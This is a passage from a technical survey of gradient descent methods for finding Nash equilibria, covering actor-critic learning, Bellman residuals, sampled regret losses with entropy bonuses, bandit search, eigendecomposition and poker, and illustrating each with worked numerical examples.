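$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i(s,j)}=-\sum_kg_k(s,j),$$

where $g_k(s,j)$ is the change in player $k$'s return when player $i$ switches to $j$. The actor therefore favours actions that raise the players' total payoff, and a player's own advantage affects only the speed. The cause lies in the critic. Once the values have caught up with the policies, $f$ is 0 at every profile, equilibrium or not, so its slope contains no information about regret.

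In the example game, action 2 always raises the total, so every run that starts with both actions in use reaches the equilibrium. The rule fails in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player 0. Defecting is dominant, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. But switching to defection always lowers the total, from 1.2 to 1 or from 1 to 0.4. From any start with both actions in use, the limiting equation leads to mutual cooperation, where each player could gain 0.4 per round by defecting.

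In a two-player zero-sum game the total is always 0, so the policies do not move once the critic's value estimates are accurate for the current policies. Prasad and colleagues assume that there are no false limit points where the smoothed sign is 0, which in zero-sum games rules out every profile that is not an equilibrium. They also acknowledge that the iterates could in principle converge to an unstable point, and they occasionally perturb the policies to prevent this.

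### What the test games show

The first test is a two-player game with one state and three actions. The first two actions form a game of matching pennies in which the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. If both players use the third action, each gets 1. The game has a mixed equilibrium, in which both toss a coin to choose between the first two actions, and a pure one, in which both use the third. Prasad and colleagues compared ON-SGSP with two older learning methods. NashQ solves a small game at every update, and Friend-Q assumes that the other player will cooperate. The table gives the outcomes of 100 runs of 10,000 rounds.

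| Outcome | NashQ | Friend-Q | ON-SGSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | 2 | 0 | 99 |
| Pure equilibrium | 3 | 60 | 1 |
| No equilibrium | 95 | 40 | 0 |

The convergence theory does not explain this success. The payoffs add up to 2 if both players use the third action and to 1 otherwise, so the limiting equation favours the third action, yet 99 runs ended without it. The step sizes may be the reason. After the first 1,000 steps, the experiments used $b_n=n^{-0.75}$ and $c_n=1/n$, which makes the policies change faster than the values, whereas the theorem requires the values to change faster.

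In the second test, two agents on a 30 × 30 grid try to stay close together, which gives 810,000 states. ON-SGSP brought them to within a 4 × 4 area after about 20 million steps, while NashQ reached only an 8 × 8 area after 50 million. For 50 million steps, ON-SGSP took about 42 minutes and NashQ nearly 50 hours. Both agents receive the same payoff, so whatever raises the total also raises each agent's own payoff, and the test cannot reveal the flaw in the proof. The experiment shows that the method scales, but it measures the distance between the agents rather than their regret.

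### Bellman residuals from recorded play

Sometimes the only information about a game is a record of past play: states, actions, payoffs and next states. Pérolat, Strub and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data*, turn the equilibrium conditions into a loss that such data can estimate. They drop the constraints and penalise two errors for each player:

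$$\sum_i\rho_i\Bigl(\bigl\lVert T^*_iv_i-v_i\bigr\rVert^2+\bigl\lVert T_iv_i-v_i\bigr\rVert^2\Bigr).$$

$(T^*_iv_i)(s)$ is the highest one-step return available to player $i$ in state $s$, and $(T_iv_i)(s)$ is the one-step return of the player's current policy. The weights $\rho_i$ add up to 1, and the norms average over the states in the data. The differences are called Bellman residuals. If both are 0 for every player, $v_i$ is the value of both player $i$'s policy and a best response, so the profile is an equilibrium.

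In general-sum games, the policies have to be variables as well as the values. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman proved in 2006 that no method based only on value functions can find stationary equilibria in all such games.

A small residual implies a small regret. If the first residual is at most $e_1$ in every state, $v_i$ is within $e_1/(1-\gamma)$ of the best-response value. If the second is at most $e_2$, it is within $e_2/(1-\gamma)$ of the policy's own value. The regret is then at most $(e_1+e_2)/(1-\gamma)$. Data control only average errors, so Pérolat and colleagues prove a version for averages. If the loss is $\ell$, the root-mean-square regret over players and states is at most

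$$\frac{\sqrt{2C\,\ell}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $C$ measures how much more often some profile could visit a state than the state appears in the data. If the record hardly covers a state that matters, $C$ is large and the bound says little. Even a small average regret permits a large regret in a few states, so they call the result a weak ε-equilibrium.

The bound is useful only if a run reaches a low loss, and bad local minima can prevent that. With one state, the best $v_i$ is halfway between the player's actual payoff and best-response payoff, and the two squared residuals then sum to half the squared regret, times the weight. With equal weights and two actions per player, the loss is therefore McKelvey's function up to a constant factor, so in the example game it has the same strict local minimum at the wrong corner.

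### Neural networks on random games

Pérolat and colleagues minimise the loss with a system they call NashNetwork. Each player has one neural network for the one-step returns and another for the policy, and gradient descent trains all of them on the sum of the residuals. After training, only the policy networks are kept.

They tested it on randomly generated games with 100 states, five actions and one, two or five players. Only one player moves in each state, and transitions are deterministic. Each player earns more the closer the game is to that player's own target state, so some players have compatible aims and others opposing ones. They knew the rules of the games, so they could compute exact best responses afterwards. On average over the states, a player could raise their total payoff by at most 8 per cent by deviating, and the results with five players were as good as with two.

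The remaining 8 per cent could come from limited data, from the networks' approximation error or from bad minima, and the experiments do not separate these causes. When the game had a complicated structure or the data were poorly distributed, one player sometimes failed to learn a good policy. A version that used a table instead of neural networks worked well with one player but became worse as the number of players grew.

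When transitions are random, a squared residual computed from a single observed next state is too large on average, because it includes the variance of the next state's value. Minimising it therefore favours policies that make the next value predictable, even if they are not best responses. Two independent samples of the next state would remove the bias, but recorded play rarely contains them. The results on games with random transitions were less conclusive.

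### Recent work on Markov games

Two papers from 2026 do not minimise such a residual. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) targets a risk-averse equilibrium instead. It gives each player in a two-player Markov game an adversary, and a Nash equilibrium of the resulting four-player game corresponds to a risk-averse equilibrium of the original. A risk-averse equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so the method avoids the bad minima of the Nash losses without removing them.

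*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) uses the gradient of each player's own payoff and bounds the error from estimating it with a limited number of sampled runs of limited length. This bound controls the noise in each step but does not determine where the steps lead. Similarly, the residual bound of Pérolat and colleagues limits how bad a profile with a given loss can be, but it does not prevent an optimisation run from ending at a spurious local minimum.

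## A loss that can be estimated by sampling, for large games

Computing any of these losses exactly requires expected payoffs, which are sums over every combination of the other players' actions. A game with $n$ players and $m$ actions per player has $nm^n$ payoffs. With seven players and 21 actions each, that is about 12.6 billion, too many to compute if each one comes from a simulation.

General-purpose software can fail even on smaller games. Gemp and colleagues ran seven of Gambit's methods, with a one-hour limit each, on a four-player game of Colonel Blotto, in which players divide coins among battlefields. Only the brute-force search for pure-strategy equilibria returned anything.

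The alternative is to sample actions from the players' current strategies and estimate the loss from the resulting payoffs, just as neural networks learn from random batches of data. Batch training works because the batch gradient is unbiased, meaning it equals the true gradient on average, but estimates of regret are biased.

### Why sampled regret is biased

Regret contains the maximum of several expected payoffs. If we replace these with sampled payoffs, the maximum tends to pick the action that was lucky in the sample, so the result is too high on average. Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*, illustrate this with a game in which the column player tosses a fair coin. The row player's payoffs are:

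| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row plays 2 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Row plays 3 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

Action 1 is the best response, so a row player who uses it has no regret. But against any single sampled column action, either action 2 or action 3 has a payoff of 1, so the estimated regret is always 1. Averaging two samples before taking the maximum lowers the estimate to 0.5 on average. More samples reduce the bias further but require more computation per step.

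The bias can hide an equilibrium. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants to go straight only if the other swerves. Gemp and colleagues plotted the sampled sum of regrets for this game, and the mixed equilibrium does not appear as a minimum. With their payoffs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the sampled sum averages 1/3 at that equilibrium, although the true sum is 0.

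McKelvey's function also contains a maximum. Raghunathan and colleagues avoid the maximum by taking a single gradient step, but with mixed strategies the result must be projected back onto valid probabilities, and that projection is not linear either. The version of McKelvey's function for all real vectors has a different problem, because it is impossible to sample an action with probability −0.08.

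### Projected gradients and two samples

In 2023, Gemp and colleagues proposed a loss that avoids the maximum. Let $g_k$ be player $k$'s payoff gradient, the list of expected payoffs of the player's actions against the others' current strategies. If a player uses every action with positive probability, the strategy is a best response exactly when all these payoffs are equal. The loss measures how unequal they are. It subtracts the average from each payoff,

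$$\Pi g_k = g_k - \frac{1}{m_k}\Bigl(\sum_j g_{kj}\Bigr)\mathbf 1,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, and adds up the squared lengths:

$$\mathcal L(x)=\sum_k \eta_k\,\lVert \Pi g_k(x)\rVert^2 .$$

The entries of $\Pi g_k$ sum to 0, so a step in that direction keeps the player's probabilities summing to 1. Gemp and colleagues show that $\mathcal L$ is also the sum of what each player would gain by taking a gradient step of size $\eta_k$ in this direction while the others keep their strategies fixed. $\mathcal L$ is the squared-gradient loss for continuous games, adapted to mixed strategies. We set every $\eta_k$ to 1 below.

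The projection is linear, so a sampled gradient gives an unbiased estimate of $\Pi g_k$. Squaring that estimate would bring the bias back, because the average square includes the variance, as with the Bellman residuals in stochastic games. The remedy is to draw two independent samples, $\hat g_k^{(1)}$ and $\hat g_k^{(2)}$, and multiply them:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\Pi\hat g_k^{(1)})^\top(\Pi\hat g_k^{(2)})\bigr]=\lVert \Pi g_k\rVert^2 .$$

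In the example game, action 2 gives the row player 0.2 or 0.8 more than action 1, depending on what the column player does. If the column player plays each action with equal probability, the average advantage is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. The square of a single sampled advantage averages 0.34, but the product of two independently sampled advantages averages 0.25.

Estimating the loss once takes two payoffs for each action of each player, or 294 in the game with seven players and 21 actions each. Sampling the player's own action as well reduces this to 14 payoffs but makes the estimate much noisier. Gradient descent also needs an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $\mathcal L$, which independent samples provide in the same way.

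The loss also bounds the regret. Player $k$'s gain from switching from $x_k$ to $z$ is $g_k^\top(z-x_k)$. The entries of $z-x_k$ sum to 0, so replacing $g_k$ with $\Pi g_k$ does not change the gain. Two mixed strategies are at most $\sqrt2$ apart, so the gain is at most $\sqrt2\,\lVert \Pi g_k\rVert$. Adding these bounds over the players shows that the maximum regret is at most $\sqrt{2n\,\mathcal L(x)}$.

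### Equilibria on the edge

The bound works in one direction only. A small loss implies a small regret, but an equilibrium can have a large loss. If a player leaves an action unused at the equilibrium, that action may pay less than the others, and the payoffs are then unequal. In the example game,

$$\mathcal L(a,b)=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.2+0.6a)^2+(0.2+0.6b)^2\bigr],$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities of the dominant action 2. This is the function $\Phi$ from the continuous games again, which is largest at the equilibrium $a=b=1$ and smallest at the wrong corner $a=b=0$. Descent goes to the wrong corner from every starting point. In the prisoner's dilemma that Gemp and colleagues plotted, defecting always gains a player the same amount, so the loss is constant and carries no information at all.

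In a two-player game, each $g_k$ is linear in the opponent's strategy, so $\mathcal L$ is a sum of squares of linear functions and therefore convex. The same holds for polymatrix games, in which each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games. If such a game has an equilibrium that uses every action, gradient descent finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time. For two players this is expected, because requiring all actions to have equal payoffs gives a set of linear equations.

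To deal with the edge, Gemp and colleagues change the game slightly. Each player receives an entropy bonus,

$$u_k^\tau(x)=u_k(x)-\tau\sum_j x_{kj}\ln x_{kj},$$

which is largest when the player mixes equally and 0 when the player uses one action for certain. The weight $\tau$ is the temperature. The slope of the bonus is infinite where a probability is 0, so at an equilibrium of the changed game every action has positive probability. These equilibria are the logit equilibria, in which an action with expected payoff $g_{kj}$ has a probability proportional to $e^{g_{kj}/\tau}$.

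The new loss $\mathcal L^\tau$ replaces $g_k$ with $g_k-\tau\ln x_k$ and is zero exactly at the logit equilibria. It is still possible to estimate it without bias, because the added term depends only on the player's own probabilities, which are known exactly. A player's entropy lies between 0 and $\ln m_k$, so the bonus changes that player's regret by at most $\tau\ln m_k$. The maximum regret in the original game is therefore at most

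$$\tau\ln\Bigl(\prod_k m_k\Bigr)+\sqrt{2n\,\mathcal L^\tau(x)} .$$

### How temperature changes the example game

With the bonus, the loss in the example game becomes

$$\mathcal L^\tau=\tfrac12\Bigl[\bigl(0.2+0.6b-\tau\ln\tfrac{a}{1-a}\bigr)^2+\bigl(0.2+0.6a-\tau\ln\tfrac{b}{1-b}\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Each bracket contains one player's total incentive to use action 2 more often. The table gives the special points on the diagonal $a=b$.

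| Temperature | Logit equilibrium | Spurious local minimum | Loss there | Saddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.795 | none | | none |
| 0.2 | 0.981 | none | | none |
| 0.1 | 0.9997 | 0.211 | 0.210 | 0.789 |
| 0.05 | above 0.9999 | 0.092 | 0.137 | 0.908 |
| 0.01 | almost exactly 1 | 0.017 | 0.063 | 0.983 |

At $\tau=0.1$ the repair works, since the loss is zero next to the true equilibrium. But the loss now has a strict local minimum at $a=b\approx0.211$, where each player would still gain by using action 2 more often. If both players do so, the payoff advantage of action 2 grows, but the entropy bonus's push away from the edge weakens by the same amount, so to first order the total incentive does not change. The joint-project game, one of the continuous games, had a spurious minimum for the same reason.

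The push weakens at a rate of $\tau/(a(1-a))$, which is at least $4\tau$, while the payoff advantage grows at a rate of 0.6. Once $\tau$ exceeds 0.15, the push always weakens faster than the advantage grows, so the total incentive falls steadily along the diagonal and the spurious minimum disappears. No other spurious stationary point exists in the square at these temperatures.

At lower temperatures, the logit equilibrium is closer to the Nash equilibrium but harder to reach by descent. On the diagonal, descent succeeds only from starting points above the saddle. At $\tau=0.1$, a run that starts with both players mixing equally ends at 0.211, and at $\tau=0.01$, descent fails from any start below 0.983.

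Starting at a high temperature and then lowering it avoids this. At $\tau=0.2$, descent reaches 0.981 from any starting point. When the temperature then drops to 0.1, that point is well above the new saddle at 0.789, so descent continues to 0.9997. Each further halving works the same way.

### ADIDAS: descent while the game cools

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proved in 1995 that, in almost all games, a unique path of logit equilibria leads from equal mixing at infinite temperature to a single Nash equilibrium at temperature zero. Gambit's `logit` routine follows this path using the full payoff table. In 2021, Gemp and colleagues showed how to follow it by sampling. Their method, ADIDAS (average deviation incentive descent with adaptive sampling), predates the unbiased loss. It minimises the sum of regrets with an entropy bonus added to each payoff, starting from equal mixing at $\tau=100$,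 and repeats these steps:

1. Every player draws an action from their current strategy.
2. For each pair of players, a simulator returns the payoffs for all combinations of those two players' actions, while the others keep the actions they drew.
3. The method updates a running average of each player's payoff gradient and uses it to take a descent step.
4. If the estimated loss is below a threshold, the method halves the temperature.

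With seven players and 21 actions, about 580,000 of these steps use as many payoffs as the full table contains.

The entropy bonus also reduces the bias, because it makes the best response change smoothly with the payoffs instead of switching suddenly to one action. In the three-action game above, the exact best response at $\tau=1$ gives action 1 a probability of 0.45, while the response to a single sample gives it 0.26 on average. At $\tau=10$ both are about 0.34. The running average reduces the bias further by reusing earlier samples.

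Gemp and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, the method converges to the equilibrium at the end of the path. They assume that the path has no branches, that the temperature falls all the way along it, and that descent reaches each logit equilibrium from anywhere within a fixed distance. The last assumption excludes spurious minima close to the path. The temperature assumption can fail even in ordinary games, because staying on the path may require raising the temperature for a while, as Turocy showed. There is no proof for sampled gradients, because some bias always remains.

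In four-player Blotto with 66 actions, `logit` at $\tau=1$ took 101 minutes to reach a sum of regrets of 0.066, while ADIDAS got below that in about three minutes. A Gambit developer estimated that the global Newton method would need 53,000 hours. Regret matching and follow-the-regularised-leader, a related learning rule, also did well in some Blotto games. ADIDAS made steady progress in two smaller games where regret matching stalled or diverged, and follow-the-regularised-leader stalled in one of them.

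The largest test used Diplomacy, a board game for seven players. Each player chose one of several trained bots to play on their behalf, and the payoffs were win rates, which Gemp and colleagues could only estimate by simulating whole games. With five bots, ADIDAS got the sum of regrets close to 0, but it used about five times as many samples as estimating every entry of the payoff table would have needed. With 21 bots, estimating the whole table would have required more than 100 million simulated games, and ADIDAS reached an estimated sum of regrets below 0.03 with less than 2.5 per cent of that number.

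In the same tests, Gemp and colleagues compared cooling with using no entropy bonus or a fixed one. In the five-bot game, the version without a bonus ended at a local minimum that was not an equilibrium. They suspect that its unstable and biased gradients were the cause. In the 21-bot game, a version with a fixed, strong bonus hardly moved from equal mixing, and the cooling schedule reached a lower loss than any fixed temperature.

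### Saddles or local minima?

If most of the bad stationary points of $\mathcal L^\tau$ are saddles, random noise should eventually push stochastic gradient descent past them. In 2023, Gemp and colleagues tested whether most are saddles, using a procedure that other researchers had developed for neural networks. They reduced several well-known games with many moves to six actions per player by sampling pure strategies at random, and set $\tau=0.1$. They looked for stationary points near random profiles and near points along 100 descent runs.

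At each stationary point, they computed the share of directions in which the loss curves downwards. This share is 0 at a local minimum, 1 at a local maximum and in between at a saddle. It tended to be larger at points with high regret, so local minima were rarer there.

This is only a tendency. In the example game at $\tau=0.1$, the spurious local minimum has a regret of 0.26, so a local minimum can have substantial regret even with two actions per player. The search for stationary points could also get stuck where the slope is not 0, because it minimised the size of the slope.

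They also compared stochastic gradient descent with ADIDAS, regret matching and follow-the-regularised-leader on four games, choosing the best settings for each method. Descent used the loss without an entropy bonus:

| Game | Result of stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|
| Variant of Shapley's game, 2 players, 3 actions | strong, because the loss is strongly convex |
| GAMUT game D7, 6 players, 5 actions | competitive with the other methods |
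| Blotto, 4 players, 66 actions | stalled at a low but positive regret |
| Blotto, 3 players, 286 actions | stalled at a low but positive regret |

Gemp and colleagues attribute the stalling to saddles and examined the curvature after 10,000 steps to confirm it. The missing entropy bonus may also have contributed. If Blotto's equilibria leave some of the many actions unused, the loss at $\tau=0$ need not be small at those equilibria, so even a perfect minimiser could end elsewhere.

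The estimates are also noisy. In the example game with an equally mixing opponent, the product of two samples averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.23. According to *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (2025), Meng and colleagues found that this variance can slow convergence. They replaced the loss with a surrogate, the Nash Advantage Loss, which needs one random sample instead of a product of two and has lower variance.

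### Searching the whole space

A method that compares values instead of following slopes cannot get stuck in a local minimum. The exclusion method, which Kimmo Berg and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2017 for games with more than two players, discards regions that provably contain no equilibrium and subdivides the rest, much like branch and bound.

A simple test of this kind uses a bound on how fast regret can change. In the example game, the row player's regret is 0.2 at the wrong corner. If neither probability changes by more than $\delta$, this regret falls by at most $1.4\delta$. Therefore, no equilibrium can have both probabilities within 0.14 of their values at the corner, and the search can discard that square.

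This test needs exact payoffs. Gemp and colleagues describe their search as a stochastic generalisation of the exclusion method. It borrows from research on bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which a player has to find the best of many machines by trying them and seeing noisy results. Here every profile is a machine, and each try returns a noisy estimate of $\mathcal L^\tau$.

The search covers the space with cubes and samples the loss in each cube several times. It discards a cube if its estimated loss exceeds the lowest estimate by more than noise and the loss's maximum slope could explain. It then halves the side length of the remaining cubes and repeats, with more samples per cube. The minimum at 0.211 in the example game does not stop this search, because the loss there is 0.21, well above 0.

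After $T$ tries, the search returns a randomly chosen profile from those it has tried. For any $w>1$, with probability at least $(1-1/w)(1-2/T^2)$, the maximum regret of that profile is at most

$$w\Bigl[\tau\ln\Bigl(\prod_k m_k\Bigr)+K\Bigl(\frac{\ln T}{T}\Bigr)^{1/(M+4)}\Bigr],$$

where $M$ is the total number of actions of all players and $K$ does not depend on $T$. Gemp and colleagues call this a polynomial rate, since the second term shrinks like a power of $T$. But that power depends on the size of the game. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the second term takes 256 times as many tries in a game with two players and two actions each. With seven players and 21 actions, it takes $2^{151}$ times as many.

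Lowering the temperature $\tau$ makes $K$ even larger, because $K$ contains a factor that grows like $e^{1/(2\tau)}$. With seven players and 21 actions, the first term falls to 0.1 only at $\tau\approx0.005$, where this factor is about $10^{46}$. A second algorithm has a rate of roughly $T^{-1/4}$ in a game of any size, but only after a number of initial tries that grows exponentially with the number of actions.

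The guarantee also assumes that every logit equilibrium at the chosen temperature is "polymatrix-isolated", meaning that the loss curves upwards from it in every direction the players can move. The equilibria are therefore isolated points. A rank test on the payoffs between pairs of players can check this condition at a given equilibrium. Without the assumption, many more cubes could have a loss close to 0, so the search could discard fewer cubes.

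Gemp and colleagues demonstrate the method on a symmetric seven-player game with two actions, whose payoffs they found by trial and error. They looked only for equilibria in which all players use the same strategy, so the search had one variable instead of 14. The game has five such equilibria, four mixed and one pure. Without an entropy bonus, the loss is small only at the four mixed ones, and adding the bonus makes it small at the pure one too. The bandit search concentrated its tries around the equilibria, using ten samples per try. Because the search had only one variable, the example does not test how the amount of computation grows with the number of variables.

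### Equilibria as eigenvalues

*Nash Equilibria via Stochastic Eigendecomposition* (Gemp, 2024) avoids minimisation by using a bonus based on Tsallis entropy, which uses powers of the probabilities instead of logarithms. With a suitable weight on the bonus, player $i$'s gradient becomes $g_i-m_i x_i^\tau$, where the power applies to each probability separately. At an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, the entries of this vector are all equal. If $1/\tau$ is a whole number and the unknowns are $x_i^\tau$ instead of $x_i$, these conditions are polynomial equations.

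For two players and $\tau=1$, the equations are linear, so a least-squares solver finds the solution directly, but this solution approximates the equilibrium less accurately. In the example game, setting $a=b=t$ reduces the conditions to $0.2+0.6t=2(2t-1)$, so $t\approx0.65$. Each player's regret there is 0.208, slightly more than at the wrong corner. With two actions, Gemp's general bound at $\tau=1$ allows a regret of 1.39, which is more than the largest possible regret.

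A weaker bonus gives a better answer until the solution leaves the set of valid strategies. Halving the bonus weight in the example game gives $t\approx0.86$ and a regret of 0.10, but halving it again gives $t=1.75$, which is not a probability. Gemp saw the same pattern in 10,000 random games of each size, where the solver often returned invalid strategies if the weight was too low. Least squares improved on equal mixing in small games, but the advantage faded as the number of actions grew from two to ten.

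With lower $\tau$ or more players, the equations are no longer linear, but we can still solve them with linear algebra. In one variable, the roots of a polynomial are the eigenvalues of a matrix built from its coefficients. For several variables, the method treats each monomial as a separate variable, which makes the equations linear. It then multiplies the equations by monomials to obtain more equations, and collects all their coefficients in a Macaulay matrix.

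The vectors that this matrix maps to 0 include the true solutions, but also linear combinations of them. In a true solution, one entry must equal another multiplied by an unknown, and this requirement turns the problem into an eigenvalue problem. Its solutions include all the equilibria of the changed game, so there is no loss to minimise and no starting point that could lead to a spurious local minimum.

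Gemp tested the method on a version of Chicken with three equilibria, using random batches of the matrix's rows. Across 100 trials, it found all three equilibria 90 per cent of the time with the whole matrix and between 79 and 91 per cent of the time with smaller batches, the smallest of which contained 12 per cent of the rows. Small batches needed more iterations.

The size of the matrix limits this method. For a fixed game, the numbers of rows and columns each grow roughly like $(1/\tau)^M$, where $M$ is again the total number of actions across all players. In a two-player game, halving the temperature multiplies each dimension by about 16 if each player has two actions, and by about a million if each has ten.

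## Gradient descent on regret with many players and hidden information

Some methods replace the regrets with losses that are easier to compute and can be estimated by sampling. Others minimise the regrets directly, in games with many players, in poker, or in thousands of games at once. Machine-learning software makes this easy to try, because it computes the gradient of any function built from sums, products and maxima, but it does not remove the spurious local minima.

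### The NashD function

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent*, which they posted online in January 2025, start from the sum of the players' best available payoffs:

$$\mathrm{NashD}(x)=\sum_i\max_j u_i(j,x_{-i}).$$

In a zero-sum game the players' actual payoffs cancel, so NashD equals the sum of regrets. For a general-sum game, Wang and colleagues add a dummy player who has a single action and receives minus the total payoff of the others. The dummy's term subtracts the real players' actual payoffs, so NashD equals the sum of regrets in the original game. In the example game, NashD is therefore the same loss as in the first section, with the same spurious local minimum at the corner where both players use action 1.

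To keep the strategies valid, the method gives each player one unrestricted number per action and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$x_{ij}=\frac{e^{\theta_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\theta_{ik}}}.$$

Gradient descent changes the parameters $\theta$, so every step stays within the set of profiles. But a player who is close to a pure strategy barely moves. With two actions, the slope in $\theta$ is the slope in the probability $a$ multiplied by $a(1-a)$, which approaches zero as $a$ approaches 0 or 1.

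This changes which runs fail in the example game, where $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities of the dominant action 2. Plain gradient flow from $a=0.6$, $b=0.1$ reaches the equilibrium because $a+b$ exceeds 2/3. Under softmax, $b$ rises too slowly while $a$ falls, and the run from the same point drifts towards the wrong corner. With very small steps, about 30 per cent of the square of starting points leads to that corner under softmax, compared with 22 per cent under plain gradient flow.

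### What the convergence theorem covers

According to the abstract, descent converges to a Nash equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$ after $T$ steps if the payoff functions are convex. The theorem is weaker, stating only that descent "locally minimizes" NashD at this rate under the same assumption.

The proof requires the payoff from each of a player's actions to be jointly convex in all the other players' strategies. The two real players in the example game satisfy this condition because each action's payoff is linear in the opponent's probability. The dummy player's payoff, $-0.2(a+b)-1.2ab$, is not jointly convex in $a$ and $b$, so the theorem, which would make NashD convex and rule out the spurious minimum, does not apply to this game.

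Few finite games satisfy the assumption, because it rules out products of different players' probabilities. Each player's payoff must be a sum of payoffs from two-player games, and the players' total payoff must be a sum of terms that each depend on one player's strategy. With two players, the games that satisfy it are exactly those that become zero-sum after payoff shifts that leave regret unchanged, and linear programming already solves those.

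The proof of the convergence rate also has a problem. It claims that the slope of NashD changes gradually, but it compares the slopes at two profiles as if the best responses were the same at both. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, NashD is $|2a-1|+|2b-1|$, where $a$ and $b$ are the players' probabilities of heads. Its slope in each variable jumps from −2 to 2 at the equilibrium, so descent with a fixed step can move back and forth across it forever. The proof also treats the probabilities as the variables, although the algorithm updates the softmax parameters.

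### Random games and GAMUT

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues ran every method for 1,000 rounds and cut the step size of their own method by a fifth every 100 rounds. They compared it with fictitious play, regret matching and, for two players, the Tsaknakis–Spirakis method. On random games with ten actions and two to six players, their method ended with the lowest maximum regret, roughly level with Tsaknakis–Spirakis on the two-player games. It failed to come first only on the smallest games, which had two players and three actions.

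The regret sometimes fell as the games grew. This is because each action's expected payoff in a random game with many players is an average over many independent numbers, which makes all actions nearly equally good. With ten actions per player and payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the maximum regret when everyone mixes equally is about 0.17 for two players and about 0.002 for six. A low regret in the six-player games is therefore weak evidence that descent works.

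The GAMUT games are a better test because their payoffs have structure. Across 100 games of each type, with three to five players, descent on NashD did best on nine types, including the prisoner's dilemma, majority voting and congestion games. Fictitious play also did well on most types. The published figures are average final regrets, so we can't tell from them how many runs ended at spurious minima. Even a successful run can end with a small positive regret. In the example game, a successful run with these step sizes would stop at a regret of about 0.002, because softmax slows descent near the equilibrium.

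### Poker and the sequence form

In poker, players act several times without seeing each other's cards. A strategy must specify how to act in each situation the player can distinguish from the others, called an information set. Three-player Kuhn poker is a small version with one card per player and one round of betting. Each player has four information sets for every card in the deck, with two actions in each. With five cards, each player has $2^{20}$ complete plans, about a million, and the payoff table would need an entry for every combination of three plans, one from each player.

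The sequence form, which dates from 1994, avoids this table. It describes a strategy by one weight for each sequence of the player's own actions, so 40 weights are enough for the five-card game. If a player with a certain card checks with probability 0.6 and then calls a bet with probability 0.5, the weight of "check" is 0.6 and the weight of "check, then call" is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The weights of calling and folding after a check must add up to the weight of checking, which is a linear constraint. Each player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own weights, just as it is linear in the player's own probabilities in a one-shot game. The sum of regrets is still non-convex because it contains products of different players' weights.

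Ganzfried minimises the sum of regrets over these weights in a method called projected exploitability descent. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute a best response $b_j$ for every player $j$ with a linear program.
2. Hold the best responses fixed and compute the slope of the sum of regrets in each player's weights, $g_i=\sum_j\nabla_{x_i}\bigl[u_j(b_j,x_{-j})-u_j(x)\bigr]$.
3. Take a step downhill and replace the result with the nearest valid set of weights, $x_i\leftarrow\Pi_{X_i}(x_i-\alpha g_i)$.

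Here $X_i$ is the set of weights that satisfy the constraints, and $\Pi_{X_i}$ maps a point to the nearest point in $X_i$. Unlike softmax, this projection lets a probability reach exactly 0 and increase again without slowing down near 0.

Ganzfried tested the method on Kuhn poker with five and six cards. Exact methods quickly become slow as the number of cards grows. With four cards, Gambit's `logit` routine took two and a half minutes and a specialised solver took 1.1 seconds, but the specialised solver did not finish the five-card game in eight hours.

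Minimising the sum worked much better than minimising the maximum regret directly. After 20,000 rounds on the five-card game, the maximum regret was 0.0016 when the loss was the sum and 0.0236 when it was the maximum. The gradient of the maximum depends only on the player who currently has the largest regret, so a step that lowers this player's regret can raise another's. The Tsaknakis–Spirakis method avoids this by choosing a direction that takes both players' regrets into account.

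### Starting from fictitious play

The comparison methods were fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which runs regret matching separately at every information set. All three methods started with every player mixing equally.

With five cards, CFR did extremely well for a few hundred rounds and then became much worse. Fictitious play improved quickly but oscillated. Descent improved more slowly but almost without interruption, and it finished with about the same maximum regret as fictitious play and a clearly lower sum of regrets. With six cards, CFR and fictitious play stayed ahead of descent throughout.

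Ganzfried then combined them by running one of the older methods for 100, 500 or 1,000 rounds and starting descent from the best profile it had visited. Fictitious play gave better starting points than CFR, and 100 rounds were too few. The best combination, with 1,000 rounds of fictitious play, brought both the summed regret and the maximum regret well below 0.0001.

A low start helps because descent cannot end at a spurious minimum with a higher loss. In the example game, every start with a sum of regrets below 0.4 leads to the equilibrium. Fictitious play easily gets below 0.4 there, since action 2 is always the best response. In other games it isn't guaranteed to get low enough, and if it doesn't, descent can still end at a spurious minimum.

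The poker results do not show whether plain descent had reached a spurious minimum. Its step size shrinks to about 0.0003 by the last round, so its steps may have become too small for it to get further. Its almost steady improvement is also consistent with a run towards a spurious minimum.

### Training against correlation instead of regret

Three-player Leduc poker, a larger game, has about $10^{472}$ pure strategies per player, and Ganzfried notes that even its sequence form does not fit in memory. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues, 2025) handles the game without descending on regret.

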